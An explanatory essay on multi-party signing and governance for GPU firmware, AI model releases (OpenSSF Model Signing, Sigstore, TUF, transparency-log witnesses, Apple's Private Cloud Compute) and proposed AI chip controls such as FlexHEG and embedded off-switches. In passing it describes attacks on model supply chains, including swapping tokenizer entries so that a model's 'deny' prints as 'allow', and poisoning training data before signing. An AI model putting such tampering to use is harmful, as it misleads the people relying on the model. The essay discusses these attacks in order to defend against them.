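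If every signer downloads the same infected compiler, they will all produce the same malicious file and take the match as evidence that it is safe. At least one signer should build the compiler from source, preferably using a different compiler.

Signers at the DNS ceremony have an easier job than signers of GPU firmware would. The HSM signs a short list of keys in a standard format, and the computer that controls it runs an open-source, reproducible operating system. GPU firmware is far larger and more varied, but after one thorough review, signers could concentrate on the differences between each release and the last one they approved.

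A group could, for example, allow two weeks for routine releases and longer for bootloader changes. It should also test whether its members check the files they approve. The vendor could occasionally circulate a file that doesn't match its description, signed with test keys that real chips reject. If every signer approved it, the group would learn that its review had missed the mismatch, at no risk to customers.

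### What outsiders can check when the source code is secret

If a chipmaker keeps its firmware's source code secret, what an outside signer can confirm depends on the access she gets.

| What the signer gets | What she can confirm | What she cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The finished file | It is the same file that other signers received, and, if it isn't encrypted, which parts changed | What all of the code does |
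| The file and some test chips | How those chips behave in her tests | Whether they will behave differently on a later date or in a larger cluster |
| Source code to read at the vendor's office | What that source code does, as far as she understands it | Whether the vendor built the file from it |
| Source code to read and compile on a computer she controls, at the vendor's office | Also that the finished file matches the source code | Whether she missed a flaw, or the compiler added one |

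The last arrangement is the most promising compromise. The computer and the source code would stay at the vendor's office, and the signer would leave with only a hash and her notes. She could publish the hash with a statement that she had reviewed and rebuilt the matching file. Customers who got a file with a different hash would know she had not approved it.

Everyone else would still have to trust the reviewer. Two reviewers with different employers and different clients would be better than one, and the vendor should not be able to replace a reviewer for asking awkward questions. To protect its trade secrets, the vendor might offer access to only the code that checks signatures and installs updates. That would be reasonable only if the hardware prevented the rest of the firmware from interfering with that code.

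A signer who receives only the finished file acts as a witness, and her signature should not imply that she checked what the firmware does.

### Urgent patches

An emergency procedure has to speed up urgent fixes without letting the vendor skip the quorum whenever it likes. The DNS officers have to travel to sign because their cards and the HSM are in one building, but firmware signers with their own devices could sign within hours from anywhere. The review takes most of the time, so the group could keep the required number of signatures and shorten only the review. In an emergency, each signer would still reproduce the build and read the changed code, but could postpone the broader tests until after the release. This would be safer if the vendor kept emergency patches small and did not bundle them with new features.

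Sometimes too few signers will be available even for that. The chip could then accept an emergency update with fewer signatures, perhaps two instead of three, on strict conditions:

- The update cannot change the boot rules, the list of signers or the minimum version.
- It stops working after a fixed period, such as 14 days, unless the full quorum approves it.
- The chip accepts only a few such updates over its lifetime, and burns a fuse for each one.
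- The vendor publishes the file's hash and an explanation on the day of release.

These conditions have drawbacks. The time limit requires a clock that neither the chip's owner nor an attacker can turn back. When the period ends, the chip must either stop working or return to the version with the security hole. Returning to the old version is usually better for a data centre, and it is possible only because the emergency update could not raise the minimum version. A limit on the number of emergency updates might also leave an old chip with none left when one is needed.

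A chip quorum could also prepare a fallback before anything goes wrong. IANA got through the pandemic by signing nine months of key lists in advance, which it could do because it knew what they would contain. A chip quorum cannot sign a patch that doesn't exist yet, but it could review and approve in advance a reduced version of the firmware with risky features, such as remote management, switched off. Owners could install that version while the signers examined the real fix. This would not help if the flaw were in a part the chip needs to run.

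Even if a malicious emergency update expired after two weeks, it could copy a customer's data or model weights on its first day. The group should therefore shorten the review before it reduces the number of signatures, and the vendor should never be able to issue an emergency update alone.

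## Model releases: signatures, several approvers and public logs

A published AI model is usually a folder that contains the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text to numbers and back. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format lets a developer sign the whole folder at once. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed it with companies including Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented the format.

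### One signature for a whole folder

If a developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine files from different releases. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that every file in the mixture would have a genuine signature, although the files were never meant to work together. One hash of the whole folder would prevent this, but it is slow to compute for a large model. Red Hat notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 gigabytes, so a 400-gigabyte model would have about 20 files.

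OMS therefore uses a hash for each file and one signature for the list:

1. The developer's signing tool hashes every file. It can process several files at the same time, and can split very large files into portions.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's name and hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a small separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user's tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the downloaded files again, and compares the results with the manifest.

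A site may offer the same weights in several file formats. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from another industry group, explains that separate hashes let a user check only the files she needs.

Suppose an attacker breaks into a download site and replaces one weight file. The user's tool would find the following (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
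|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| Weights, part 2 | a094 | e3b8 |
| Tokenizer | 1f60 | 1f60 |
| Configuration | c8a5 | c8a5 |

The second row doesn't match, so the check fails. If the attacker edits the manifest to list e3b8, the manifest's signature check fails instead. The attacker could sign the edited manifest with his own key, but the user's tool would then show a different signer. This protects the user only if they know whose signature to expect and learned it from a source the attacker doesn't control.

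Replacing the tokenizer would be easier than replacing weights, and possibly as harmful. Nvidia notes that tokenizers are plain-text files that are easy to read and edit. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) explains that a language model produces only numbers, which the tokenizer decodes into text for the user or another program. If an attacker swapped the tokenizer's entries for "allow" and "deny", a model's "deny" would be printed as "allow", even though its weights were unchanged. The manifest covers the tokenizer, so this change would fail the check too.

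In its example, Red Hat signs one of IBM's Granite models, verifies it, and then deletes the configuration file. A second verification fails with a signature mismatch.

An attacker could still offer a complete older release with its genuine signature. All the hashes would match, even if the developer had withdrawn that release because of a serious flaw. OMS has no equivalent of a chip's rollback protection, so the user needs another way to find out which release is current.

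### Signing with an account instead of a stored key

OMS accepts signatures made with ordinary keys, including keys in hardware security modules. It also works with Sigstore, a public signing service that lets developers sign without storing a long-lived key. The developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate linking a new key to that account, the developer's tool signs the manifest with the key, and a public log records the signing. A thief who later copied the developer's disk would find no signing key, unlike the thieves who robbed MSI.

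However, a thief who took over the account could sign new models in the developer's name. So could the company that runs the login service, since Sigstore relies on it to confirm who has logged in. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its version of the signing tool, advises developers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. This would reveal a stolen account only after the thief had signed something with it.

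IBM's *Signature verification* explains how users check the signature on a Granite model. IBM signs the models through Sigstore with its own login service, and the user's command must name both that service and the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com. IBM calls the feature experimental.

### Who signs models today

Nvidia has the most developed system. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue. An Nvidia white paper, in a copy from August 2025, says only that the company has started signing models in the catalogue and that complete coverage is an eventual goal. Both statements may be true if the catalogue also contains other publishers' models, but a user should check that the particular version she wants is signed.

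Some of the models that Nvidia signs come from other developers. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* uses Meta's Llama 3.1 as its example and checks it with Nvidia's certificate. A successful check shows that the files are the ones Nvidia published, but doesn't independently show that they match what Meta released.

The instructions also have a weakness, because users following them download the certificate from the same NGC service that supplies the model and the signature. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three, and a new user's check would still succeed. Someone who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change. The "Signed" badge on the website gives even less protection, because the same attacker could display it on anything.

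Google has worked on model signing for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. *Case Study* also says that Google and its partners "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but calls the work an experiment, so it is unclear how many Kaggle models are signed.

Automatic signing would reach many more developers but give the hosting site more power. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model. This is true if the developer signs before uploading and the user checks the signature independently. In the Kaggle prototype, the site vouches for the uploader's identity, so a compromised site could alter a model and sign it in the uploader's name.

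In April 2025, Red Hat still hoped for future integration with sites such as Hugging Face. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models on the site. If the developer has signed a model, users can check their own copies without relying on the host's investigation.

Software that refuses unsigned models seems to be less common than software that can check a model's signature. Nvidia's NIM packages, which contain a model and the program that runs it, automatically compare the downloaded files with checksums, but a user who wants to check Nvidia's signature must do so by hand. Red Hat hoped that 2025 would bring company servers that admit only signed models. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that organisations write their own policy of this kind and check models again just before loading them, since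 someone could alter the files after the download.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) lets users learn which release is current and which keys to trust, neither of which OMS covers. It divides this work among four roles, each with its own keys. The dates below come from the 9 June 2026 version of Thomson Reuters' status page for the TUF system it runs (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

| Role | What it signs | Expires | Signatures required |
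|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds for all four roles | 4 June 2027 | 1 of 1, by a named person |
| Targets | The names and hashes of approved files | 8 June 2027 | 1 of 1, by the same person |
| Snapshot | The current version of the targets list | 18 June 2026 | 1 of 1, by an online key |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | 16 June 2026 | 1 of 1, by an online key |

The short expiry dates stop an attacker from hiding new releases for long. Someone who controls a user's internet connection can keep offering the same old timestamp, but the user's software will reject it once it expires, within days. The online keys have to be on a connected computer because they are used so often. Someone who steals them can delay updates, but cannot approve a malicious file without the targets key.

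Each role can require signatures from several people, although Thomson Reuters requires only one. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys* gives the example of an organisation with five root keys. All five holders take part in the set-up, during which the organisation chooses how many of them must sign later changes.

The root role can replace any key, including its own. Suppose version 7 of the root file names five keys and requires three signatures. Version 8 must be signed with three of those keys, which shows that the existing group approved the change. It must also be signed with enough of the keys it names to meet its own threshold, which shows that the new holders can use their keys. A computer that has version 5 fetches versions 6, 7 and 8 in order and checks each against the one before.

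Someone who steals one or two of the five keys therefore cannot take over, and the remaining three holders can remove the stolen keys.

### Sigstore's five key holders

Sigstore uses TUF to tell its users which certificate authority and which logs to trust. In Petrov's (2026) account of setting up a private Sigstore service, every computer needed an up-to-date list of keys and addresses once signing worked, and copying the list by hand was inconvenient. With TUF, an administrator installs the first root file once, and later key changes arrive automatically.

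Five people hold the root keys for the public Sigstore service. The project chose them for their expertise, from a range of industries and companies, according to *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) from CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software. A 2024 copy of Sigstore's signing instructions says that each holder has a hardware key and that three of the five must sign the root and targets files by default. Kukkonen's *Rewriting root signing* (2024) says the project had by then rewritten its process around a new tool, so the current threshold may be different. A 2026 copy of Sigstore's *Our foundations of trust* still lists five holders, who are responsible for all policy changes.

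These five people share control of Sigstore's list of trusted certificate authorities, but they don't approve individual models, so IBM can sign a Granite model without their agreement. Under the 2024 rule, any three of them could add a false certificate authority to the list, which could then issue certificates in IBM's name. Each developer still signs alone, and one that wants several people to approve a release has to arrange that separately.

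### An illustration: three approvals for one release

The following arrangement is hypothetical but built from existing tools. It requires approval from the developer's security team, its safety team and an outside evaluator.

1. Engineers assemble the model's files and create the manifest. The hash of the manifest, *H*, stands for the whole model.
2. The security team computes *H* again on its own computer. It signs a statement that the files are the ones that training and packaging produced.
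3. The safety team tests the model. It signs a statement that contains *H* and the hash of its test report.
4. The outside evaluator runs her own tests and signs a similar statement.
5. The developer's TUF targets role has three keys, one for each approver, and requires all three signatures before it lists *H* as a release.

The Coalition for Secure AI already recommends signed statements of this kind. It distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, how it was made, and its properties, such as a test score. It also allows other organisations to add their own claims to a developer's model. If a release turned out badly, investigators could see what each approver had vouched for.

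The evaluator's signature is the hardest to make meaningful. If she tests the model through the developer's website, she doesn't have the files and cannot compute *H*, so she has to accept the developer's word that the website uses the same model. This is a form of blind signing. As with secret firmware, she could instead test the files at the developer's office on a computer she controls.

The developer also needs a root group to change the approvers. It could keep two root keys, give one each to two evaluation organisations and a standards body, and require any three of the five keys for a change. Neither the developer alone nor the two evaluation organisations together could then replace the approvers.

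| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Thief steals the security team's key | He still needs two more signatures |
| Management orders both internal teams to approve | The evaluator can still refuse |
| Evaluator closes down | No releases until three root holders name a replacement |
| Someone changes the tokenizer after approval | *H* changes, and all three approvers must sign again |
| All three approvers miss a dangerous ability | The release goes ahead |

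Signing again after every change could become tedious, because developers often release compressed versions of a model or fix small mistakes in its configuration. After a configuration fix, approvers can compare the separate hashes in the old and new manifests, see that the weights are identical, and concentrate on the files that changed. A compressed version, however, has different weights and may behave differently in ways that matter for safety.

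The outside evaluator has a real veto only if the developer cannot run the model without her signature. A developer can program its own servers to require all three signatures, but its management can also order engineers to remove that check. Customers who never receive the model files would have no way to notice.

Supporters of OMS often mention regulation. Maruseac and colleagues say signatures help with audits and regulatory reporting, and the Coalition for Secure AI expects companies to need more cryptographic proof as AI rules become more specific. Neither names a law that requires a signed model or three approvals. It is unclear whether any law or audit commitment from 2026 requires either.

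### Apple's public log of server software

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduces the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple alone writes and signs the server software. But according to Apple's announcement, quoted in Willison (2024), users' devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software.

The system works roughly like this:

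1. Apple builds a software release, signs it and adds its hash to a public transparency log.
2. A server starts the release through secure boot and produces an attestation with the same hash.
3. The user's device checks that the attestation is genuine and that the hash is in the log.
4. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only a server with approved software can read it.

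A log with millions of entries would be too large for a phone to download, so logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. For example, a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, hashes each entry, then hashes the results for A and B together to get *AB*, and those for C and D to get *CD*. It then hashes *AB* and *CD* together to get a single root hash, which it signs along with the number of entries.

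To prove that C is in the log, the log supplies the hash of D and the value *AB*. The phone hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D to get *CD*, and combines *CD* with *AB*. If the result equals the signed root hash, the log contains C. The number of hashes in the proof grows very slowly as the log gets larger. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for logs of this kind, includes an example with 20,852,163 entries. A proof for that log needs at most 25 hashes, because 2^25 is about 33.6 million. At 32 bytes each, 25 hashes take up 800 bytes.

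A similar short proof shows that a newer version of the log contains every entry from an older version, in the same order. If the log's operator deletes or changes an entry, it cannot produce this proof.

### What Apple's log would reveal

The log makes it much harder to secretly change the software for one customer. If a government gave Apple an order like the 2016 one, but for Private Cloud Compute, Apple would have to add the weakened software to the public log, or customers' devices would not use it. The public would then know that another version existed, but not whom it was for.

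Outsiders must also be able to examine that version. In a 2024 text copied on the German forum ComputerBase, Apple promises to publish every software image within 90 days of its appearance in the log or when relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers inspect a release, run it in a simulated server on a Mac and check the log's consistency. Apple has also published the source code for some components and pays researchers who find serious flaws.

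If Apple logged a malicious release today, researchers would see its hash immediately but might wait almost three months for the image. Customers' devices would accept the release in the meantime. Even with the image, researchers might miss a well-hidden flaw.

Apple also signs the iPhone software that checks the log, so it could release an update without the check, perhaps for a single phone. The attestations depend on hardware that Apple designed. The log makes it more likely that someone would notice a bad release, but Apple can still sign one alone.

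An AI developer could adapt this design for the releases in the illustration. Its servers would attest to *H* as well as to their software, and customers' programs would refuse a server unless *H* was in the log with all three approvals. The developer would not have to publish the weights, because *H* reveals nothing useful about them. Customers would learn when the model changed, but would depend on the approvers to find out how it had changed. The manifest should also include any hidden instructions and safety filters, because changes to these can alter the service even when the weights stay the same.

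### How witnesses keep a log honest

A dishonest log operator could carry out a split-view attack by keeping two internally consistent versions of the log, one with a secret entry for the victim's phone and one without it for everyone else. Users can be sure they see the same log only if someone compares what different users receive, so Google (2025) goes too far in saying that Sigstore's public log ensures such attacks "are not possible" and that every user gets exactly the same model. Even with that comparison, a developer could sign two different versions of a model for two customers and log both, and each customer's check would succeed.

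Independent organisations called witnesses do the comparing. Each witness remembers the latest root hash it has seen from a log. When the log grows, the witness signs the new version only after receiving proof that it contains the old one. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that several witnesses together keep the log's users on one shared history. A user's device can require signatures from a certain number of witnesses before it trusts any entry.

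A simple majority is enough only if every witness is honest. Suppose a device requires signatures from 3 of 5 witnesses, and one witness is dishonest. The dishonest witness can sign two conflicting versions of the log. The operator shows the first version to two honest witnesses and the second to the other two, so each version gets three signatures.

In general, suppose there are *n* witnesses, *f* of them dishonest, and the device requires *k* signatures. Each version needs *k* − *f* signatures from honest witnesses, and no honest witness will sign both. The attack therefore fails if 2(*k* − *f*) > *n* − *f*, which simplifies to 2*k* > *n* + *f*.

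| Rule | Dishonest witnesses it can withstand | Unavailable witnesses that stop new entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that every device uses the same five witnesses. If the victim's device accepts a different group, the operator can show its false version to that group alone.

Witnesses don't judge whether an entry is legitimate. If a thief uses a developer's account to sign a doctored model, the witnesses will confirm that the log contains the signature, and a user's check will succeed. Detection depends on a monitor, who reads the entries and recognises the ones that should not be there. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, writes that witnesses ensure the bad entry cannot later be hidden, so a monitor who sees the same history can find it.

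Software also has to count witnesses and logs correctly. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a 2026 flaw in a Sigstore software library. Users could require proof from more than one log, in case an attacker controlled one of them. But the library counted entries without checking that they came from different logs, so an attacker who controlled one log could forge several entries and satisfy the rule. Sigstore's popular signing tool Cosign was not affected because it required only one log. A chip that counts signatures could have the same flaw, accepting two signatures from one party as two approvals.

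### What a signed model can still hide

A signature does not show what happened to a model before signing. If an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign the compromised model, and every later signature check will succeed. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. Two signatures would narrow down when the change happened, but would not reveal problems introduced during training. The Coalition also accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

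The Coalition's claim that signing protects intellectual property is less convincing. A signature can help a developer show that a model is its own, and it stops others from passing off their models as the developer's. But a thief who copies the weights can delete the signature file and run the model on his own computers. To publish it, he can change one number in each weight file, so that none of the hashes match, and sign the result in his own name.

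More signatures would not stop the thief, because his computer does not check for them. Stopping him would require chips that run only under approved rules.

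## FlexHEG: AI chips whose rules change only by joint approval

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a proposal for AI chips that check how their owners use them and can block uses that break agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the proposal and is the first part of a three-part study. The second part is an engineering report by Petrie and Aarne, and the third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers treaties between states. If the chip accepted only rules that several states had signed, none of them could change the rules alone.

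### How the chip would apply a rule

FlexHEG adds a "guarantee processor" and a sealed enclosure to an AI chip. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. The enclosure protects both the chip and the processor. If someone breaks in, the enclosure wipes the secret keys, and it can also permanently disable the chip by blowing many tiny fuses. The guarantee processor has no connection to this self-destruct system, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

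In its milder form, the processor only produces signed claims, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. In its stronger form, it blocks any computation that breaks a ruleset. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the right to set that ruleset. To help protect a model's weights from theft, one possible rule would have the processor encrypt them before they left the device, so that only approved FlexHEG devices could decrypt them.

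Petrie and Aarne explain how a cluster of chips could count the computation behind a model. Each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data, and sends the list along with its results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only a single running total, B would send back a total of 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 to that again and report 5,000. With separate counts, A reports the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

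A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as fresh data. To prevent this, the processor could require an auditor's statement about where large amounts of data came from, or hold the data back for three months. Those delays would add up to more than two years for a developer who wanted to train with ten times the permitted computation.

### What exists in late 2026

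FlexHEG is still a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and gave FlexHEG "requires R&D", its rating for plausible ideas with no working prototype. A related idea, requiring several parties to approve a large training run before it starts, got the lowest rating, "speculative". Someone may have built a prototype since then or in private. Many of the components are ordinary products.

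| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation on the AI chip | On sale in Nvidia's H100 |
| Counters that record how much work a GPU does | In the H100, but intended for debugging |
| Open-source root of trust on which to base the guarantee processor | Available (Caliptra and OpenTitan) |
| Device that measures a chip's power use from outside | Prototype by April 2025 |
| Complete FlexHEG device with a sealed enclosure | Design |
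| Joint approval of its rules | Pseudocode |

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. That looks very unlikely for a version built into the chip. They roughly estimate that adding the hardware to all leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced models. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the transition would end between late 2030 and late 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would meanwhile keep running with few or no guarantees.

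### Counting the signatures

An early outline of the idea, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), already had several parties jointly renewing the firmware that checks the rules, for example by multisignature. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for such a check. The guarantee processor holds a list of *n* authorised signers with their public keys, and a required number *k*. When an update arrives, the processor takes these steps:

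1. It hashes the new firmware.
2. It goes through the signatures one by one, skipping any from a signer who is not on the list or whom it has already counted.
3. It verifies each remaining signature with that signer's public key, and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
4. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

Suppose seven states, A to G, share control, and five must sign each update. An update arrives with two signatures from A, one each from B, C and D, and one from an outsider. The chip counts A once and ignores the outsider, so it finds only four valid signers and rejects the update. If it didn't check for duplicates, it would count A's second signature as the fifth and accept the update. The Sigstore library flaw of 2026 was a mistake of this kind.

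The pseudocode detects duplicates by the signer's name, so a state that got two names and two keys onto the list would have two votes. Whoever draws up the first list must make sure the seven keys belong to seven independent parties.

The update needs signatures from five of the seven states, so it can still pass if two refuse but fails if three do. Under any *k*-of-*n* rule, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs at least *n* − *k* votes to block new rules by itself, which is one too few. For seven votes with five required, their formula gives two. A state that negotiated for two votes on that basis would have no veto, because the other five votes would be enough to approve an update.

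Petrie and Aarne also suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. Seven signers might choose these:

| Change | Signatures required | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Move a limit on computation within a preset range | 4 | 4 |
| Replace the firmware or the ruleset | 5 | 3 |
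| Change the list of signers or the thresholds | 6 | 2 |

The stricter rule for changing the list of signers matters because an update can alter both the list and the code that counts signatures. If five signatures were enough for everything, states A to E could approve an update that removed F and G and lowered the requirement to three. Any three of the remaining states could then approve updates that used to require five signatures.

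The hardware must also prevent ordinary firmware from changing the list or the counting code. Otherwise, the five states could hide such a change in a routine update.

### Why expiry gives power to those who refuse

An owner who only wants to prove which rules a chip follows can install updates whenever they like, because the chip's attestation identifies its ruleset. But owners who dislike a new rule would not install it, so enforcing the rule requires the chip to stop working under the old ruleset.

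Petrie and colleagues suggest firmware that expires, for example after three months. The guarantee processor then blocks the chip until the owner installs a newer version. Petrie and Aarne describe time-limited licences that serve the same purpose. Each licence specifies the oldest firmware version allowed, and the chip stops if its firmware is older than that or if it has no current licence. Owners can deliver licences by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

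A three-month licence lets an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce this delay but make more work for owners. If the chip timed its licence by counting processing cycles instead of using a secure clock, an owner could switch chips off and save the remaining licence time for later.

Expiry makes a refusal to sign much more powerful. If three of the seven states rejected every update, all the chips would stop within three months, and those states could use that threat to extract concessions on other matters. Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous case, in which a state secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign anything, so that everyone else's chips stop while its own keep running.

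### Keeping the chips running when signers disagree

Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires all approvers to sign new rules but lets a smaller number extend the current ones, so the chips keep running under the old rules if negotiations fail. The hard part is deciding how many signatures an extension should need. A low threshold lets states that have publicly accepted stricter rules secretly extend the old ones and use them in their own data centres, while a high threshold lets a small group block the extension and shut down all the chips.

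The following table is for seven approvers, and assumes that the same group blocks any new ruleset too.

| Signatures needed for an extension | States that could secretly extend the old rules | States that could shut down the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to eight, so any change that makes one abuse harder makes the other easier. Requiring four signatures is a reasonable compromise for seven independent states. With only three approvers, requiring two signatures for an extension would let any two of them threaten the third with a shutdown.

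Chips could also make secret extensions harder by attesting to their firmware version and using rollback protection to prevent a return to the old rules. These safeguards work for chips that other states can check, but a state could claim to have lost some in transit and run them in a hidden data centre.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and blocks conflicting ones. If an update needed signatures from five of seven states and an extension of the old rules needed four, at least two states would have to sign both for both to pass, and their processors would block that. The processors would not help if an extension needed only two signatures, because the two states that had not signed the update could sign the extension without conflict. The details still need research, and a state could evade the scheme by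 keeping a copy of its key outside the processor.

A chip with expired firmware could fall back to a permanent, more restrictive ruleset instead of stopping completely. These rules might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow network connection, or let owners keep running models that the approvers had once declared safe. This would protect ordinary users from a shutdown and from approvers who wanted to censor small models. However, nobody could withdraw the fallback, so a security flaw in it would remain unless owners chose to install a fix. The limit is also hard to set, because a generous one would let owners ignore the approvers and a tight one would be hardly better than a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback to be too difficult for early versions.

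Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. The simplest way to build one is to let owners skip any update, so that they install only those that give them more freedom. No one could later impose an abusive rule or stop the chips by refusing to sign. But the approvers could not tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger or force owners to fix a flaw. They would have to start with very strict rules and relax them as they learned more, which few buyers would accept unless a serious accident had already frightened governments.

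### A veto for each major state, or a vote

Aarne and Petrie prefer to give each major state a veto over new rules. No coalition could then write rules that slowed down a rival's chips or forced the rival to share its technology. But the state least worried about a risk would decide whether there is a rule against it. Adding approvers worsens this problem and slows agreement. Smaller states could share one veto as a bloc.

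With supermajority voting, one reluctant state cannot block a rule that nearly everyone wants. But major states would probably each demand enough votes to block a rule alone, which would bring back the veto. Suppose there are 10 votes and a rule needs 8. Blocking takes 3, so three major states might insist on 3 votes each, leaving 1 for everyone else. That last vote would never change the outcome, because the three major states together have 9 votes, and any two of them plus the last vote have only 7.

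If a new rule needs 10 of 12 votes, blocking it still takes 3 votes. If three major states have 3 votes each and three smaller states have 1 each, a new rule needs all the major states and at least one smaller one. The smaller states then share a veto like the one Aarne and Petrie propose.

I think vetoes are the more realistic choice for rules that could stop a country's AI industry, because a government that could be outvoted would probably not join.

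### Two designs for an off-switch

Before FlexHEG, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, described a simpler mechanism called offline licensing. It decides only whether a chip may run, whatever the owner wants to compute. A regulator issues a licence for one chip, with a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, and the chip uses it as follows:

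1. When it starts, the chip looks for a licence that names it and has the regulator's signature.
2. It rejects the licence unless the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and then permanently records the new number.
3. It adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days. Owners could stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests the regulator ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before sending more.

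The main attraction is speed, since Petrie thought the manufacturer could deliver the mechanism to new and existing chips within a year through a firmware update. But the manufacturer could also use new firmware to bypass the regulators, as it could under Representative Foster's plan for export licences. Petrie suggested requiring signatures from perhaps two-thirds of a group of regulators, in case one regulator's key leaks, but this would not stop the manufacturer, or anyone who stole its signing key, from bypassing them.

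*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control something the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. Each block starts with no usage allowance when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and works only after it receives a licence signed for that number, so an owner cannot reuse an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

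The public key for checking licences is part of the chip's wiring, so a firmware update cannot replace it. This removes the manufacturer's easiest way around the regulators, at least once the chip has left the factory. But if the signing key is stolen, the chip will always accept licences signed with it. To address this, Petrie proposes requiring a quorum to use the signing key and giving different batches of chips different keys.

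Losing the licence key would be just as serious, because all the chips would stop and nobody could restart them. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, although each complete backup gives thieves another target. Dividing the backup key among several holders, as IANA does for the DNS root key, would reduce the risk of theft.

| | Offline licensing | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG |
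|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Whether the chip runs | Whether the chip runs | Which computations the chip runs |
| What enforces it | Firmware signed by the manufacturer | Thousands of circuits in the chip | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure |
| Could it cover existing chips? | Yes | No | Partly, with added hardware |
| Can signers change later? | Yes, in a firmware update | Not if each has a key in the wiring | Yes, if enough current signers agree |
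| Who could bypass the quorum? | The manufacturer, at any time | Whoever makes the chip, before delivery | Whoever makes the guarantee processor, before delivery |

### Who holds the licence key

Even an elaborate decision system is of little use if one party can ignore the result. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI agent decide together whether it may keep running, by contributing units of a special currency for or against it. To favour broad support over wealth, the system adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each count as (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)^2 = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 counts as 36, so the agent may keep running.

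The chip checks only for a signed licence, so the holder of the signing key could refuse to issue one after this vote, or issue one even after a vote against the agent. Chandra and colleagues recognise the problem and write that whoever holds the key "is the governance authority". They suggest a regulator, an independent custodian or a threshold group of stakeholder representatives, but don't choose between them. Foster's plan doesn't settle who should hold the key either.

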